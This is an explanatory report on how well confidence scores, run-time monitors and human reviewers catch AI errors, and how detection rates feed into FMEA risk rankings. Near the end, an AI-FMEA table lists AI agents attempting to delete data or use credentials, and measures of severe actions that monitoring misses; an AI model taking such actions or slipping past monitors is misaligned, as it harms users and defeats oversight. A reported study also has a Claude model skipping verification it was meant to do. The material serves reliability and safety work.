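These methods assume that calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. In the example with 99 failures, the next failure has an 80% chance of scoring below the threshold only because its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. If the hospital hires doctors whose accents lead the recogniser to make errors with higher confidence, new failures will tend to rank near the top. If half of them score above the threshold, the detection rate will be 50% instead of the guaranteed 80%.

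Collecting more of the old cases doesn't help, since it only measures the old detection rate more precisely. Including a few cases of every kind in the calibration set isn't enough either. The calibration set for the single bad-weather threshold included foggy images, but the threshold still failed in fog because its guarantee covered only the average over all four conditions. A car can drive through fog for an hour, and the guarantee doesn't cover the detection rate during that hour.

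Some methods give more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new one. Farinhas and colleagues (2024) used this approach on simulated data with abrupt changes and reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a target of 20%. Taylor and colleagues, who report this result, point out that the bound for such methods depends on how much the new cases differ from the old ones, which nobody knows in practice, so the weights are educated guesses.

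### Thresholds after retraining

A safety requirement also has to still apply after the model is updated. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. They conclude that a fixed confidence threshold can't serve as a requirement.

The evidence comes from image classifiers with two kinds of confidence score. One classifier learns to output its own confidence, and the other averages the predictions of several networks. Both scores separated right labels from wrong ones about equally well, but the learned scores were generally lower. A threshold of 0.7 on the learned scores was roughly equivalent to 0.9 on the averaged ones. A requirement to "review everything below 0.9" would therefore have a different effect on each classifier, and that effect could change whenever developers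 retrain one of them.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend specifying the results that the threshold has to achieve:

- a maximum for the share of all inputs that are wrong and score above the threshold
- a minimum for the share of all inputs that are right and score above the threshold

Developers then choose a new threshold after each round of training to meet both limits. The minimum is needed because a system that sent everything for review would release no errors but would be useless.

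In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 120 wrong outputs (12% of the total) and 680 right ones (68%) scored above the threshold and were released. The residual error rate is higher, at 15%, because it counts only the 800 released outputs. On a dataset of German traffic signs, some methods kept wrong released outputs below 0.1% of the total and right ones above 80%. Bloomfield and colleagues call the dataset limited and say the results would still need to improve a lot for a real system.

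A limit on released errors can be a better requirement than a minimum detection rate. Suppose retraining cuts the overall error rate in the example from 19.5% to 12%, mostly by fixing errors that the check already caught. Confident errors, which the check misses, now make up 9% of all outputs. The detection rate has fallen from 38% to 25%, but the new version releases a quarter fewer errors.

### Monitors that use other signals

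Catching a confident error requires some signal other than the model's score. Bloomfield and colleagues describe three kinds of run-time monitor, a separate check that operates alongside the model:

- An environment monitor checks that the inputs are of a kind the model can handle. For example, a light sensor can show that it is too dark for a drone's camera.
- A health monitor looks for signs of trouble in the model. One version makes small changes to the input and checks whether the output stays the same.
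- A behaviour monitor compares the output with fixed limits, such as a maximum speed for the weather.

One suggestion is to keep machine learning out of the monitors, so that engineers can verify them with ordinary methods. A monitor with outside information can also find missing outputs, which have no confidence score to check. For example, if a map shows a traffic light at a junction and the camera system detects none, the monitor can flag the mismatch.

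Such monitors deserve more testing than they have had. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports that a monitor caught 29 of 31 failures by a pedestrian detector in 100 difficult simulated drives and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary ones. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%.

A bigger limitation is that this monitor depends on the detector's own confidence. Its rule requires a pedestrian within 30 metres to score above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. Yang and Wang used the same rule to decide which drives counted as failures, so the 94% doesn't measure what share of all dangerous mistakes the monitor would catch. In both failures it missed, the detector had labelled the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue.

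However, the monitor caught one failure without relying on a low score. Glare from a low sun made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor flagged the failure because it had been tracking the pedestrian, who disappeared without leaving the area. Tracking can therefore expose some missed objects, but not a pedestrian the detector never found.

STAC detects robot failures without using a confidence score. It compares the robot's latest planned movements with the plan the robot made a moment earlier and treats disagreement as a sign of trouble. Podolinsky and colleagues measured the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. On unseen tasks in the main simulator, STAC averaged 22% to 29%, and their own network averaged 39% to 47%. Random alarms would catch at most 20%, so STAC was only slightly better than chance.

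Several models can also check each other. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each find 90% of objects, a majority vote finds 99.1%. But independence is hard to achieve. If heavy rain, for example, hides 5% of objects from all five sensors, the vote can't find more than 95%.

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, use disagreement between five vision models as a warning that stop-sign detection may be unreliable. This method also relies on the models' scores, and all five models were trained on the same image collection. Scores below 0.20 count as zero, so if every model misses the sign, their disagreement is also zero. To detect that failure, a system would also have to use the low average score, and it would still need some other reason to expect a sign there.

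Their calculations also show that a change in conditions can turn a harmless delay into a failure. At 30 miles per hour, a car with a reaction time of one second needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt but 51 metres on wet asphalt. A system that recognises a stop sign from 40 metres away therefore leaves enough room to stop only when the road is dry.

### What to measure again, and when

After any change to the model or to the software that calculates its scores, a team should run the new version on labelled test inputs before release. The team can use half of the inputs to choose a new threshold and the other half to measure the detection rate. The detection rate would look too high if it were measured on the inputs used to choose the threshold.

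Each new condition, such as a new hospital, microphone or type of weather, needs its own labelled sample, because a pooled result can hide a problem in one condition, as it did in fog. Until the sample is ready, the team can review a larger share of the outputs or restrict where the system operates.

The mix of failures can change without any obvious event, so the team also needs to check a random sample of unflagged outputs regularly and record the type of each error. Suppose 5% of unflagged outputs are normally wrong, and the team checks 100 a month and investigates if it finds 10 or more errors. Chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 3% of months. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the team would have a 55% chance of noticing in the first month and an 80% chance within two. That may be too slow for dangerous errors, for which a bigger sample would be worth the extra work.

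Between samples, the team can track the share of outputs flagged, the average score and the share of flagged outputs that turn out to be wrong. A sudden change in any of them is a good reason to take an extra sample immediately. Steady figures are much weaker evidence that nothing has changed. If the accuracy of outputs scored 0.95 falls from 95% to 85% but the scores don't change, all three figures stay the same.

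## How many flagged failures do human reviewers correct?

A flag prevents harm only if a reviewer notices the error, corrects it properly and does so in time. A pharmacist who spots an overdose after the nurse has given the injection hasn't prevented anything. People also correct some errors without a flag, so the share of failures that the whole process corrects has two parts:

share corrected = detection rate × chance of noticing × chance of correcting × chance of being in time + (1 − detection rate) × chance of correction without a flag

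Each chance applies only to the errors that passed the previous step. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the check flags 75 of 195 errors, or 38%. Suppose reviewers notice 80% of the flagged errors, correct 92% of those they notice, and finish 95% of the corrections in time. They then correct 70% of the flagged errors in time (0.80 × 0.92 × 0.95), which is about 52 errors, or 27% of all errors. If readers also find and fix 5% of the 120 unflagged errors, the share corrected rises to 30%. A detection rating based on the 38% would therefore be too optimistic.

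Flags can also reduce the number of errors that people find through ordinary review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food-assistance payments. It assumes that software flags 80% of detectable errors and that people correct 80% of those, so they correct 64% of detectable errors through flags. Unflagged cases can still get an ordinary review, but flagged cases aren't reviewed again, so a failed correction does more harm than a missed flag. With both kinds of review, 25 jurisdictions met their target when the software flagged only 60% of detectable errors, and 24 did when people corrected a smaller share of the flagged ones. This difference is small and depends on assumed rates.

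### How many errors do people notice?

The 80% in the example may be too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. If reviewers noticed a third of the flagged errors in the example and corrected all of those in time, they would fix 13% of all errors.

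The physicians missed omissions about as often as factual errors. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that omissions are a harder problem in legal drafting. A lawyer can look up an invented citation, but nothing in the draft points to a precedent that the software missed, so the lawyer has to redo the research to find it. AI reviewers also have trouble with omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions.

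People notice missing words more easily when they know what the text should contain. Nowrin and Vertanen (2025), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, asked 48 people to dictate 40 short sentences each. Google's recogniser transcribed the sentences, and a synthetic voice read each transcript back once. Participants judged whether it matched what they had said and marked any errors. They found 62% of missing words, 49% of wrong words and only 2% of added words.

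The voice read the transcripts in four ways, two of which depended on the recogniser's confidence score. Each participant heard ten sentences read in each way.

| Playback | Sentences judged correctly | Average time to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed (200 words a minute) | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Always slow (140 words a minute) | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow only if the score was below 0.93 | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
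| A beep first if the score was below 0.93 | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Nowrin and Vertanen chose the 0.93 threshold in a pilot with 12 people, where it flagged 85% of the sentences with errors and 25% of those without.

Slowing down only the doubtful sentences worked significantly better than slowing down all of them. It also did better than normal playback, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.1), so the study doesn't establish that the confidence scores helped. In Kuhn and colleagues' study, highlighting low-scoring words didn't increase the number of corrections.

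The percentages in the table include error-free sentences that participants correctly accepted, so they aren't detection rates. Participants located 49% of the errors across all four versions, yet for each version at least 86% of participants said that errors were easy to identify. There were too few errors to compare how many people located in each version.

### Do miscalibrated scores mislead reviewers?

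In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants looked at photos and guessed whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an AI's answer with a confidence score and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

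In the first experiment, participants did ten practice tasks without learning the right answers. In the second, they read a statement that the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and got feedback on their practice answers. The table shows the results from the 30 tasks that followed, on which participants got no feedback in either experiment. Misuse means accepting the AI's wrong advice, and disuse means rejecting its correct advice.

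| AI's average confidence | Warning and feedback? | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (underconfident) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
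| 80% (overconfident) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

When the AI was overconfident, people accepted more of its wrong answers, and when it was underconfident, they rejected more of its right ones. Either way, they lost almost half the benefit of the AI's help. Without a warning, only 26% recognised that the AI was overconfident and 29% that it was underconfident.

With the warning and feedback, about three-quarters of participants recognised the miscalibration. Those working with the overconfident AI then accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so their accuracy was no better than without the warning (p = 0.62). They came to distrust the AI's answers as well as its scores, although its accuracy hadn't changed. The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback.

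General disclaimers may have even less effect. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated their trust in passages of advice at 3.94 out of 5 on average, and trust was generally high whichever disclaimer came with the passage.

People can learn to correct for miscalibration if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers were right, using only its confidence scores. After each of the 50 judgements, participants found out whether the AI had been right. With an overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten. With an underconfident AI, the share of correct judgements rose from 62% to 88%. But when wrong answers tended to get higher scores, 44% of participants were still below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials.

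This setting was unusually good for learning because feedback was immediate and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have judged 97% of them correctly. A reviewer who sees only low-scoring outputs can't learn how often high-scoring ones are wrong. Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs would help, and a team needs to do that anyway to measure its detection rate.

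Another option is to hide the score, or even the answer, from the reviewer. Across ten experiments on checking AI-written facts, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and evidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 122 items went to people because the AI's confidence was low. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, and people who saw its answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not. Showing reviewers the AI's answer can therefore undo the benefit of flagging an output.

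Confidence scores don't always influence people so strongly. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, the AI's confidence didn't strongly predict whether people changed their answers. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes by 12%. People may rely less on the score when they have better evidence.

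### How over-trust reduces checking

A reviewer who thinks a draft is reliable may stop checking too soon. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a study of how much time AI drafting really saves, treats checking as a search. If an error takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of still not having found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as:

chance that the draft still has an unfound error × minutes saved by finding it ÷ κ > 1

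Suppose κ is 5, and an error takes 10 minutes to fix now but wastes 600 if it gets through. Finding it saves 590 minutes, so the reviewer should stop once the chance of an unfound error drops to 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. If 30% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer reaches that point after 5 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.0085) = 17.8 minutes, having found 97% of the errors. A reviewer who believes only 3% of drafts contain one will stop after 6.3 minutes, having found only 72% of the errors. The real chance of an unfound error is then still 8.5%.

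Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, so the results may not apply to people. A Claude model checked 40 short briefs, each with nine figures based on company accounts. Twelve of the briefs contained a planted error. The model could look up any line of the accounts, but its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 600.

| Error rate stated in the instructions | Average lookups | Planted errors caught | Briefs released with an error |
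|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | 9 | 12 of 12 | 0% |
| 3% | about 2 | 3 of 12 | 22.5% |
| 3%, with a warning that such claims are unverified | about 2 | 5 of 12 | 17.5% |

Whenever the model looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the error. Over-trust made it check less without making it worse at judging what it checked. The warning hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews that included it, the model noted that the 3% was unverified and then looked up nothing. An overconfident score could have the same effect, since a score of 0.97 also implies a 3% chance of error.

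The catch rate also depended on the type of error. In separate tests with one to nine lookups, the reviewer caught 89% of the figures that came from the wrong company. It caught 44% to 67% of the other types, including out-of-date figures and swapped digits. A figure copied from another company appears twice in the brief, which probably makes it easier to spot.

Real errors may not leave such clues, so tests with planted errors can overstate the share that reviewers catch. Lijo planned to compare planted errors with real ones, but the model that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Planted errors are also more common than real ones usually are. Lijo cites a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, who found that people searching images often miss targets that rarely appear. The physicians who caught a quarter to a third of planted errors might therefore catch a smaller share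 in their normal work.

### When is a review worth its cost?

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule from four quantities:

- q, the probability that the output is correct
- L, the loss if someone uses a wrong output
- c, the cost of a review
- r, the probability that the output is still wrong after the review

Releasing the output unreviewed costs (1 − q) × L on average, and reviewing it costs c + r × L. Review is the cheaper choice when c + r × L < (1 − q) × L. Dividing by L and rearranging gives:

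q < 1 − r − c ÷ L

If a review costs $7, an error costs $100, and 3% of outputs are still wrong after review, the team should review every output whose probability of being correct is below 1 − 0.03 − 7/100 = 0.90.

The rule treats r as a fixed number, but in practice it depends on how many errors there were to begin with. If reviewers correct a share h of the errors and don't introduce new ones, r is (1 − q) × (1 − h), and the rule becomes:

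q < 1 − c ÷ (h × L)

With h at 70%, the threshold is again 0.90. If reviewers correct only 30% of errors, it falls to 0.77, because fewer reviews are worth paying for. The threshold also rises with the loss, reaching 0.999 for an error that costs $10,000, such as a wrong insulin dose. A reviewer would then check the "80 units" in the opening example despite its score of 0.96.

Miscalibration leads a team to apply the rule wrongly. In the example of 1,000 outputs, 800 have a score of 0.95 but are only 85% accurate. If the score were right, a review would prevent an average loss of 0.05 × 0.70 × $100 = $3.50, less than the $7 it costs, so a team that trusts the scores skips it. The review would actually prevent $10.50, so skipping it loses the team $3.50 per output, or $2,800 in all. Underconfidence leads the team to pay for reviews that aren't worth their cost. If outputs scored 0.80 are really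 95% accurate, the team spends $7 on each review to prevent an average loss of $3.50.

To estimate how well reviewers do, Lonkar recommends recording how many machine errors they correct, how many they accept, and how many correct outputs they wrongly change. A team can't get these numbers from the confidence scores.

### Risk and the value of a review

Reviewing an output saves (1 − q) × h × L − c on average, so the output most likely to be wrong is not always the best one to review. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being wrong, but reviewers would fix the error only 10% of the time. Another has a 50% chance of being wrong, and reviewers would fix the error 80% of the time. Reviewing the first answer prevents 0.09 errors on average, while reviewing the second prevents 0.40.

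In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of ranking answers for review. They used 720 constructed answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and only 144 (20%) could be reviewed. One ranking used only the estimated risk of error. The other multiplied that risk by how easy the error would be to fix and how serious it was.

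Reviewers saw about 40% of the wrong answers with either ranking, the most the budget allowed. They corrected only 12% of the wrong answers with the first ranking, but 28% with the second. The second ranking favoured wrong numbers, which a reviewer can replace with the right ones from the table. It left all the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence unreviewed, because it is less clear how to fix them.

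No people took part in this test. Park and colleagues estimated themselves how fixable each type of error was, and the advantage disappeared when they raised all of those estimates by 0.2. The second ranking also left more serious errors unreviewed, raising the severity-weighted share of unreviewed errors from 55% to 67%. The test counted only corrections, but a reviewer who can't fix an answer can often still prevent harm by withholding it.

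## How does a wrong detection rate change the ranking of failures?

Teams that use FMEA start with the failure that has the highest risk priority number (RPN). The RPN is the product of three numbers, one of which is the detection rating, so a team that overestimates its detection rate can start with the wrong failure.

Whether a wrong detection rate changes the ranking depends on the rating scale. *FMEA Based Risk Assessment of Component Failure Modes in Industrial Radiography* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2016) uses a scale that rates a check 4 if it detects 56% to 65% of failures and 6 if it detects 36% to 45%. Suppose failure A has severity 8, occurrence 5 and the detection rates from the example of 1,000 outputs, where the confidence scores implied 58% but the true rate was 38%. Failure B has severity 7, occurrence 5 and a measured detection rate of 40%.

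| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the implied rate of 58% | 8 | 5 | 4 | 160 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 6 | 210 |
| A, with the measured rate of 38% | 8 | 5 | 6 | 240 |

A team that trusts the scores works on B first. A team that measures the rate works on A first.

The order changes because only A's rating was wrong. If B's rating also came from overconfident scores and should have been 8, B's RPN would be 280 and B would still rank first. The ranking is therefore most at risk when a team measures the detection rate for some failures and calculates it from confidence scores for others.

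A wrong rate can also make a failure look safe enough to leave alone. Pandey and colleagues studied portable devices that image welds with a radioactive source, which the operator winds out through a guide tube and then back into its shielding. A team of ten rated 56 ways parts could fail, and the highest RPN was 216, for damage inside the guide tube that could trap the source. The team rated this failure 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 9 for detection. The detection rating was 9 because nobody had a method for inspecting the inside of the tube.

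The team recommended developing one. Suppose a new inspection method is supposed to find 58% of damaged tubes. The RPN would fall to 8 × 3 × 4 = 96, below the limit of 100 that the team had set for acceptable risks. If the method really finds 38%, the RPN is 144 and the team should do more. (Such limits vary a lot. Pandey and colleagues cite one analysis that accepts anything below 200 and another that calls for drastic action above 150.)

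### Detection rating scales

The same error makes no difference on the radiotherapy scale that Mercolli and colleagues use. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) gives the full scale, on which a check that misses 20% of failures gets a 9 and one that misses more gets a 10. According to the confidence scores, A misses 42% of failures, but it actually misses 62%. Both rates get a 10, so A's RPN is 400 either way. B also gets a 10 and has an RPN of 350, so A ranks first even before the error is corrected.

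| Detection rate | Rating in industrial radiography | Rating in radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 1 | 4 |
| 95% | 1 | 6 |
| 90% | 1 | 7 |
| 80% | 2 | 9 |
| 58% | 4 | 10 |
| 38% | 6 | 10 |

The radiotherapy scale separates good checks from very good ones. A team that claims to catch 99% of failures but catches 95% should change its rating from 4 to 6, the same two-step change as for failure A. On the radiography scale, both detection rates get a 1, although a check that catches 95% of failures misses five times as many as one that catches 99%.

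Most of the detection rates measured for speech recognition in earlier sections were between 35% and 65%. Checks with those rates would all score 10 on the radiotherapy scale. That score is a fair warning about how much they miss, but a team could raise its detection rate from 38% to 75% without changing the RPN. On the radiography scale, the same improvement would lower the score from 6 to 3.

A team also has to check that a scale measures the right kind of detection. Pandey and colleagues rate the chance of noticing a worn part before it fails. A review of low-scoring outputs starts after the model has made its mistake, so the team needs to rate the chance that someone catches the mistake before it does harm. The team can reuse the percentages for this, but not the verbal descriptions beside them, such as "until device inspection is carried out".

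### When the same scores supply two ratings

If teams also use confidence scores to estimate occurrence, overconfident scores make both the occurrence and detection ratings too low. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the scores implied 95 errors, but there were 195.

Suppose a failure has severity 8, and the scores imply that it affects one output in 200. That rate gets an occurrence rating of 6 on Pandey and colleagues' scale. If the failure is really twice as common, its rating should be 7.

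| Ratings corrected | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 192 |
| Occurrence only | 7 | 4 | 224 |
| Detection only | 6 | 6 | 288 |
| Both | 7 | 6 | 336 |

Correcting both ratings raises the RPN by 75%. In the example, the check missed 120 errors, three times the implied 40, because there were twice as many errors as implied and the share it missed was 1.5 times as large.

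The two mistakes can partly cancel in the RPN. In an earlier variation of the example, scores were accurate above the review threshold and underconfident below it. The scores implied 95 errors and a 58% detection rate, but there were only 65 errors and the detection rate was 38%. A team using those scores would set occurrence too high and detection too low.

On the radiotherapy scale, the occurrence and detection ratings may not help rank frequent errors. Occurrence reaches 10 once a failure affects more than 5% of cases, so error rates of 9.5% and 19.5% both get a 10. If detection is also 10, the RPN is severity × 100. A team could get a finer ranking only by splitting the errors into narrower types, each with its own frequency.

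Standard methods for describing how much a risk priority number (RPN) might vary also assume that its three ratings are independent. *Probability Distribution of Risk Priority Numbers in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Mahmoudvand, Fiori Maccioni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a probability model without that assumption.

Dependence between the occurrence and detection ratings can change the chance of a high RPN much more than it changes the average. Suppose severity is 8, and occurrence and detection are each equally likely to be 4 or 6. If the two are independent, the RPN is 128 a quarter of the time, 192 half the time and 288 a quarter of the time. If they are always equal, it is 128 or 288 with equal probability. The average rises from 200 to 208, while the chance of an RPN above 250 rises from 25% to 50%.

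Mahmoudvand and colleagues use a Bayesian method, which combines prior assumptions with the observed ratings. In simulations, their estimates were more accurate and more stable than the alternatives. Their model also fitted two real datasets better than competing models did, one of AI risk assessments and one of fire risks at a gas refinery. They compared the models using p-values and the Akaike information criterion, which measures how closely a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters.

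A model can fit the ratings well even when the ratings are wrong. If overconfident scores have lowered both the occurrence and detection ratings, the model can describe how the two vary together, but finding their shared error requires outputs with known answers.

### Objections to the RPN

The oldest objection to the risk priority number (RPN) is that it multiplies ordinal ratings. The steps between these ratings have no fixed size, so an 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4 and the product has no clear meaning. On Pandey and colleagues' scales, raising the occurrence rating from 4 to 6 means failures become ten times as frequent, from one in 2,000 uses to one in 200. Raising the detection rating from 4 to 6 means the share of missed failures grows by only about half, yet both changes multiply the RPN by 1.5.

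Rankings based on ordinal scales can put a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox and colleagues in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard that combines a frequency category with a severity category, the first leak would count as a medium risk and the second as high. But the first leak adds up to 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, over five times as much as the second.

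Very different failures can also share an RPN, or rank in an order that few people would defend. In the radiography study, a damaged source capsule that could scatter radioactive pellets had severity 9, which covers possible deaths, and detection 10, because the user has no way to test for it. Since this failure was very rare, with occurrence 1, its RPN was 90 and it counted as acceptable. A guide tube that had lost its flexibility had severity 6, but its RPN was 120 and it needed corrective action.

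Another problem is that assessors disagree. Emert and colleagues cite a study in which RPNs varied by an order of magnitude even among experienced assessors. Smaller differences in the individual ratings can produce a gap that large because the ratings are multiplied. If one assessor gives a failure 4, 4 and 4 and another gives it 9, 9 and 8, the RPNs are 64 and 648.

The change from 160 to 240 for failure A looks small compared with that, but disagreement between assessors and a wrong detection rate need different remedies. A team can reduce disagreement by averaging many people's ratings or having them discuss the failure. Neither helps if everyone has read in the same report that the check catches 58% of failures, because they will all give it a 4.

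Assessors can also disagree about which rating a check should affect. Suppose software corrects some misheard doses before an editor sees them. One assessor might say that these failures never occurred and lower the occurrence rating. Another might say that they occurred and the software detected them, and lower the detection rating. If a team does both, it counts the same check twice.

### Should detection lower the rank of a severe hazard?

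Krisper objects that good detection can greatly reduce the RPN without reducing the hazard itself. On Pandey and colleagues' scale, a failure with severity 10, occurrence 5 and an 80% detection rate, which is rated 2, has an RPN of 10 × 5 × 2 = 100. It ranks below a failure rated 5 for severity, occurrence and detection, which has an RPN of 125, even though the first could kill someone and the second would cause a minor injury.

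The argument for including detection is that a failure does no harm if someone catches and corrects it in time. Without a detection rating, adding a good check would leave the ranking unchanged, and a team couldn't use the analysis to choose between checks. Mercolli and colleagues make a similar point with a fault tree, a diagram of the events that lead to an accident. In their example, a wrong prediction from the model harms a patient only if the physicians also fail to recognise it, so improving either the model's predictions or the physicians' ability to spot errors protects the patient.

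This argument is sound as long as the detection rate is right and reviewers correct what the check flags. But a severe failure can rank low solely because of its estimated detection rate. If the 80% came from overconfident scores and the real rate is 38%, the severe failure's RPN is 300 instead of 100. A team can guard against this by giving severe failures the worst detection rating until it has measured the detection rate for those failures specifically.

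Emert and colleagues accept the objections to the RPN but defend a narrower use, using the same scales to compare several checks within one process. They don't treat the RPN as a measure of real risk or rely on the rank of any single failure.

Researchers rated 44 failures in proton therapy using scores from five treatment centres. They first rated the process without any checks of individual patients' treatment plans, then again with each of three checks. Analysing the treatment machine's log files lowered the total risk priority number (RPN) by 40.3%, measuring the radiation dose lowered it by 34.7%, and a second dose calculation lowered it by 8.5%.

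Comparing totals makes the result less sensitive to one odd rating and removes some errors that affect every check alike, such as a severity scale that is too harsh. But it doesn't correct a detection rate that is wrong for only one check. The log files lead measurement by less than six percentage points, and a modest overestimate of how many failures the log files reveal could account for that.

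### Alternatives to the RPN

Car manufacturers have largely replaced the product of severity, occurrence and detection with action priority, which uses a lookup table. Industry groups in the US and Germany publish the method in a joint handbook, and *Application of Monte Carlo Simulation to Study the Probability of Confidence Level* (Sun, Yeh and Pai, 2022) examines it through simulation. The table assigns each combination of the three numbers a high, medium or low priority and gives most weight to severity, so a rare but deadly failure can't drop down the list merely because their product is small.

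A table is less sensitive to small errors, but it also gives less detail. Suppose it assigns medium priority to every failure with severity 7 or 8, occurrence 4 or 5 and detection from 2 to 6. Failures A and B are then both medium, and correcting A's detection rating from 4 to 6 doesn't change its priority. If the correct rating were 7 and the table classed that as high priority, the correction would move A up a category. The team still has to decide which medium-priority failures to fix first.

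Another option is to drop the ratings and estimate the harm directly:

expected undetected harm = number of failures × (1 − detection rate) × harm per missed failure

Suppose failures A and B each happen 1,000 times in a million outputs. The check for B misses 600 cases. The check for A misses 620, but the confidence scores put the number at 420, so A is ranked below B when it should be ranked above.

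A team that trusts the scores would rank A first only if a missed A does more than 600 ÷ 420 = 1.43 times as much harm as a missed B. With the measured rate, the threshold falls to 600 ÷ 620 = 0.97 times. The wrong detection rate therefore changes the order only if a missed A is between 0.97 and 1.43 times as harmful as a missed B. If it is twice as harmful, A comes first either way. We can't tell from the severity ratings of 8 and 7 whether the order changes, because they don't measure how much worse A is.

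This approach also doesn't require a separate occurrence rating. The number of failures multiplied by the share missed is the number of missed failures, which a team can estimate directly from a random sample of unflagged outputs.

Different harms are hard to put on one scale. A team can often estimate the cost of a delayed delivery, but comparing a delayed diagnosis with a breach of privacy involves a judgement about values. A severity rating from 1 to 10 includes that judgement without making it explicit.

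Krisper argues for replacing single ratings with ranges or probability distributions. In a Monte Carlo simulation, software draws a value from each range, calculates the loss and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting curve shows the chance of losing more than any given amount, which a team can compare with the losses it is willing to accept.

Even a simple range can show whether a ranking is reliable. In the earlier example, checking 100 unflagged outputs gave a 95% interval of 28.5% to 52% for the detection rate. On Pandey and colleagues' scale, those limits correspond to ratings of 7 and 5, so A's RPN is between 200 and 280. B's is 210, so the order isn't quite certain. If all error rates seemed equally plausible before the sample, there is about a 90% chance that A should rank first.

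With 400 checks and the same share of errors, the interval is 33% to 45%. A's RPN is then between 240 and 280, so A ranks above B across the whole interval. The team can therefore choose how many outputs to check based on how precise the estimate must be to rank the two failures. If B had an RPN of 100, the first 100 checks would have been enough.

### Detection in AI-FMEA and functional safety

Some newer versions of FMEA are made specifically for AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes an AI-FMEA that lists each failure with its typical causes, the signals that could reveal it and the controls that could prevent or limit it. This AI-FMEA covers both language models that take actions with software tools and models that only produce an answer.

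| Failure | Signals | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Errors with high confidence, calibration gaps | Calibration, automating only some cases, passing doubtful cases to people |
| Unsupported claims | Missing citations, contradictions with the source | Checks on where a claim came from |
| Unsound reasoning | Contradictions between repeated attempts, actions that don't match the plan | Checks on the reasoning before the system acts |
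| Unsafe actions | Attempts to delete data or use credentials | Minimal permissions, an independent check before each action |

Overconfidence is treated here as a separate failure, whereas in an ordinary FMEA worksheet it would be one reason another failure has the wrong detection rating. Both signals used to detect overconfidence require outputs with known answers.

The table lists signals for each failure without rating detection. This avoids false precision, but it doesn't show how often each signal appears when the failure happens. For example, looking up a citation might expose an invented reference, but it wouldn't catch a real reference that doesn't support the claim. A team still needs a detection rate for each signal to tell which failures are poorly covered.

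Pan and colleagues propose measurements for a system in use, including the number of severe actions that monitoring misses, the time it takes to detect and contain a problem, and the share of unsafe actions that a control intercepts before they affect anything outside the system. The last is a detection rate limited to unsafe actions, with a clear definition of "in time".

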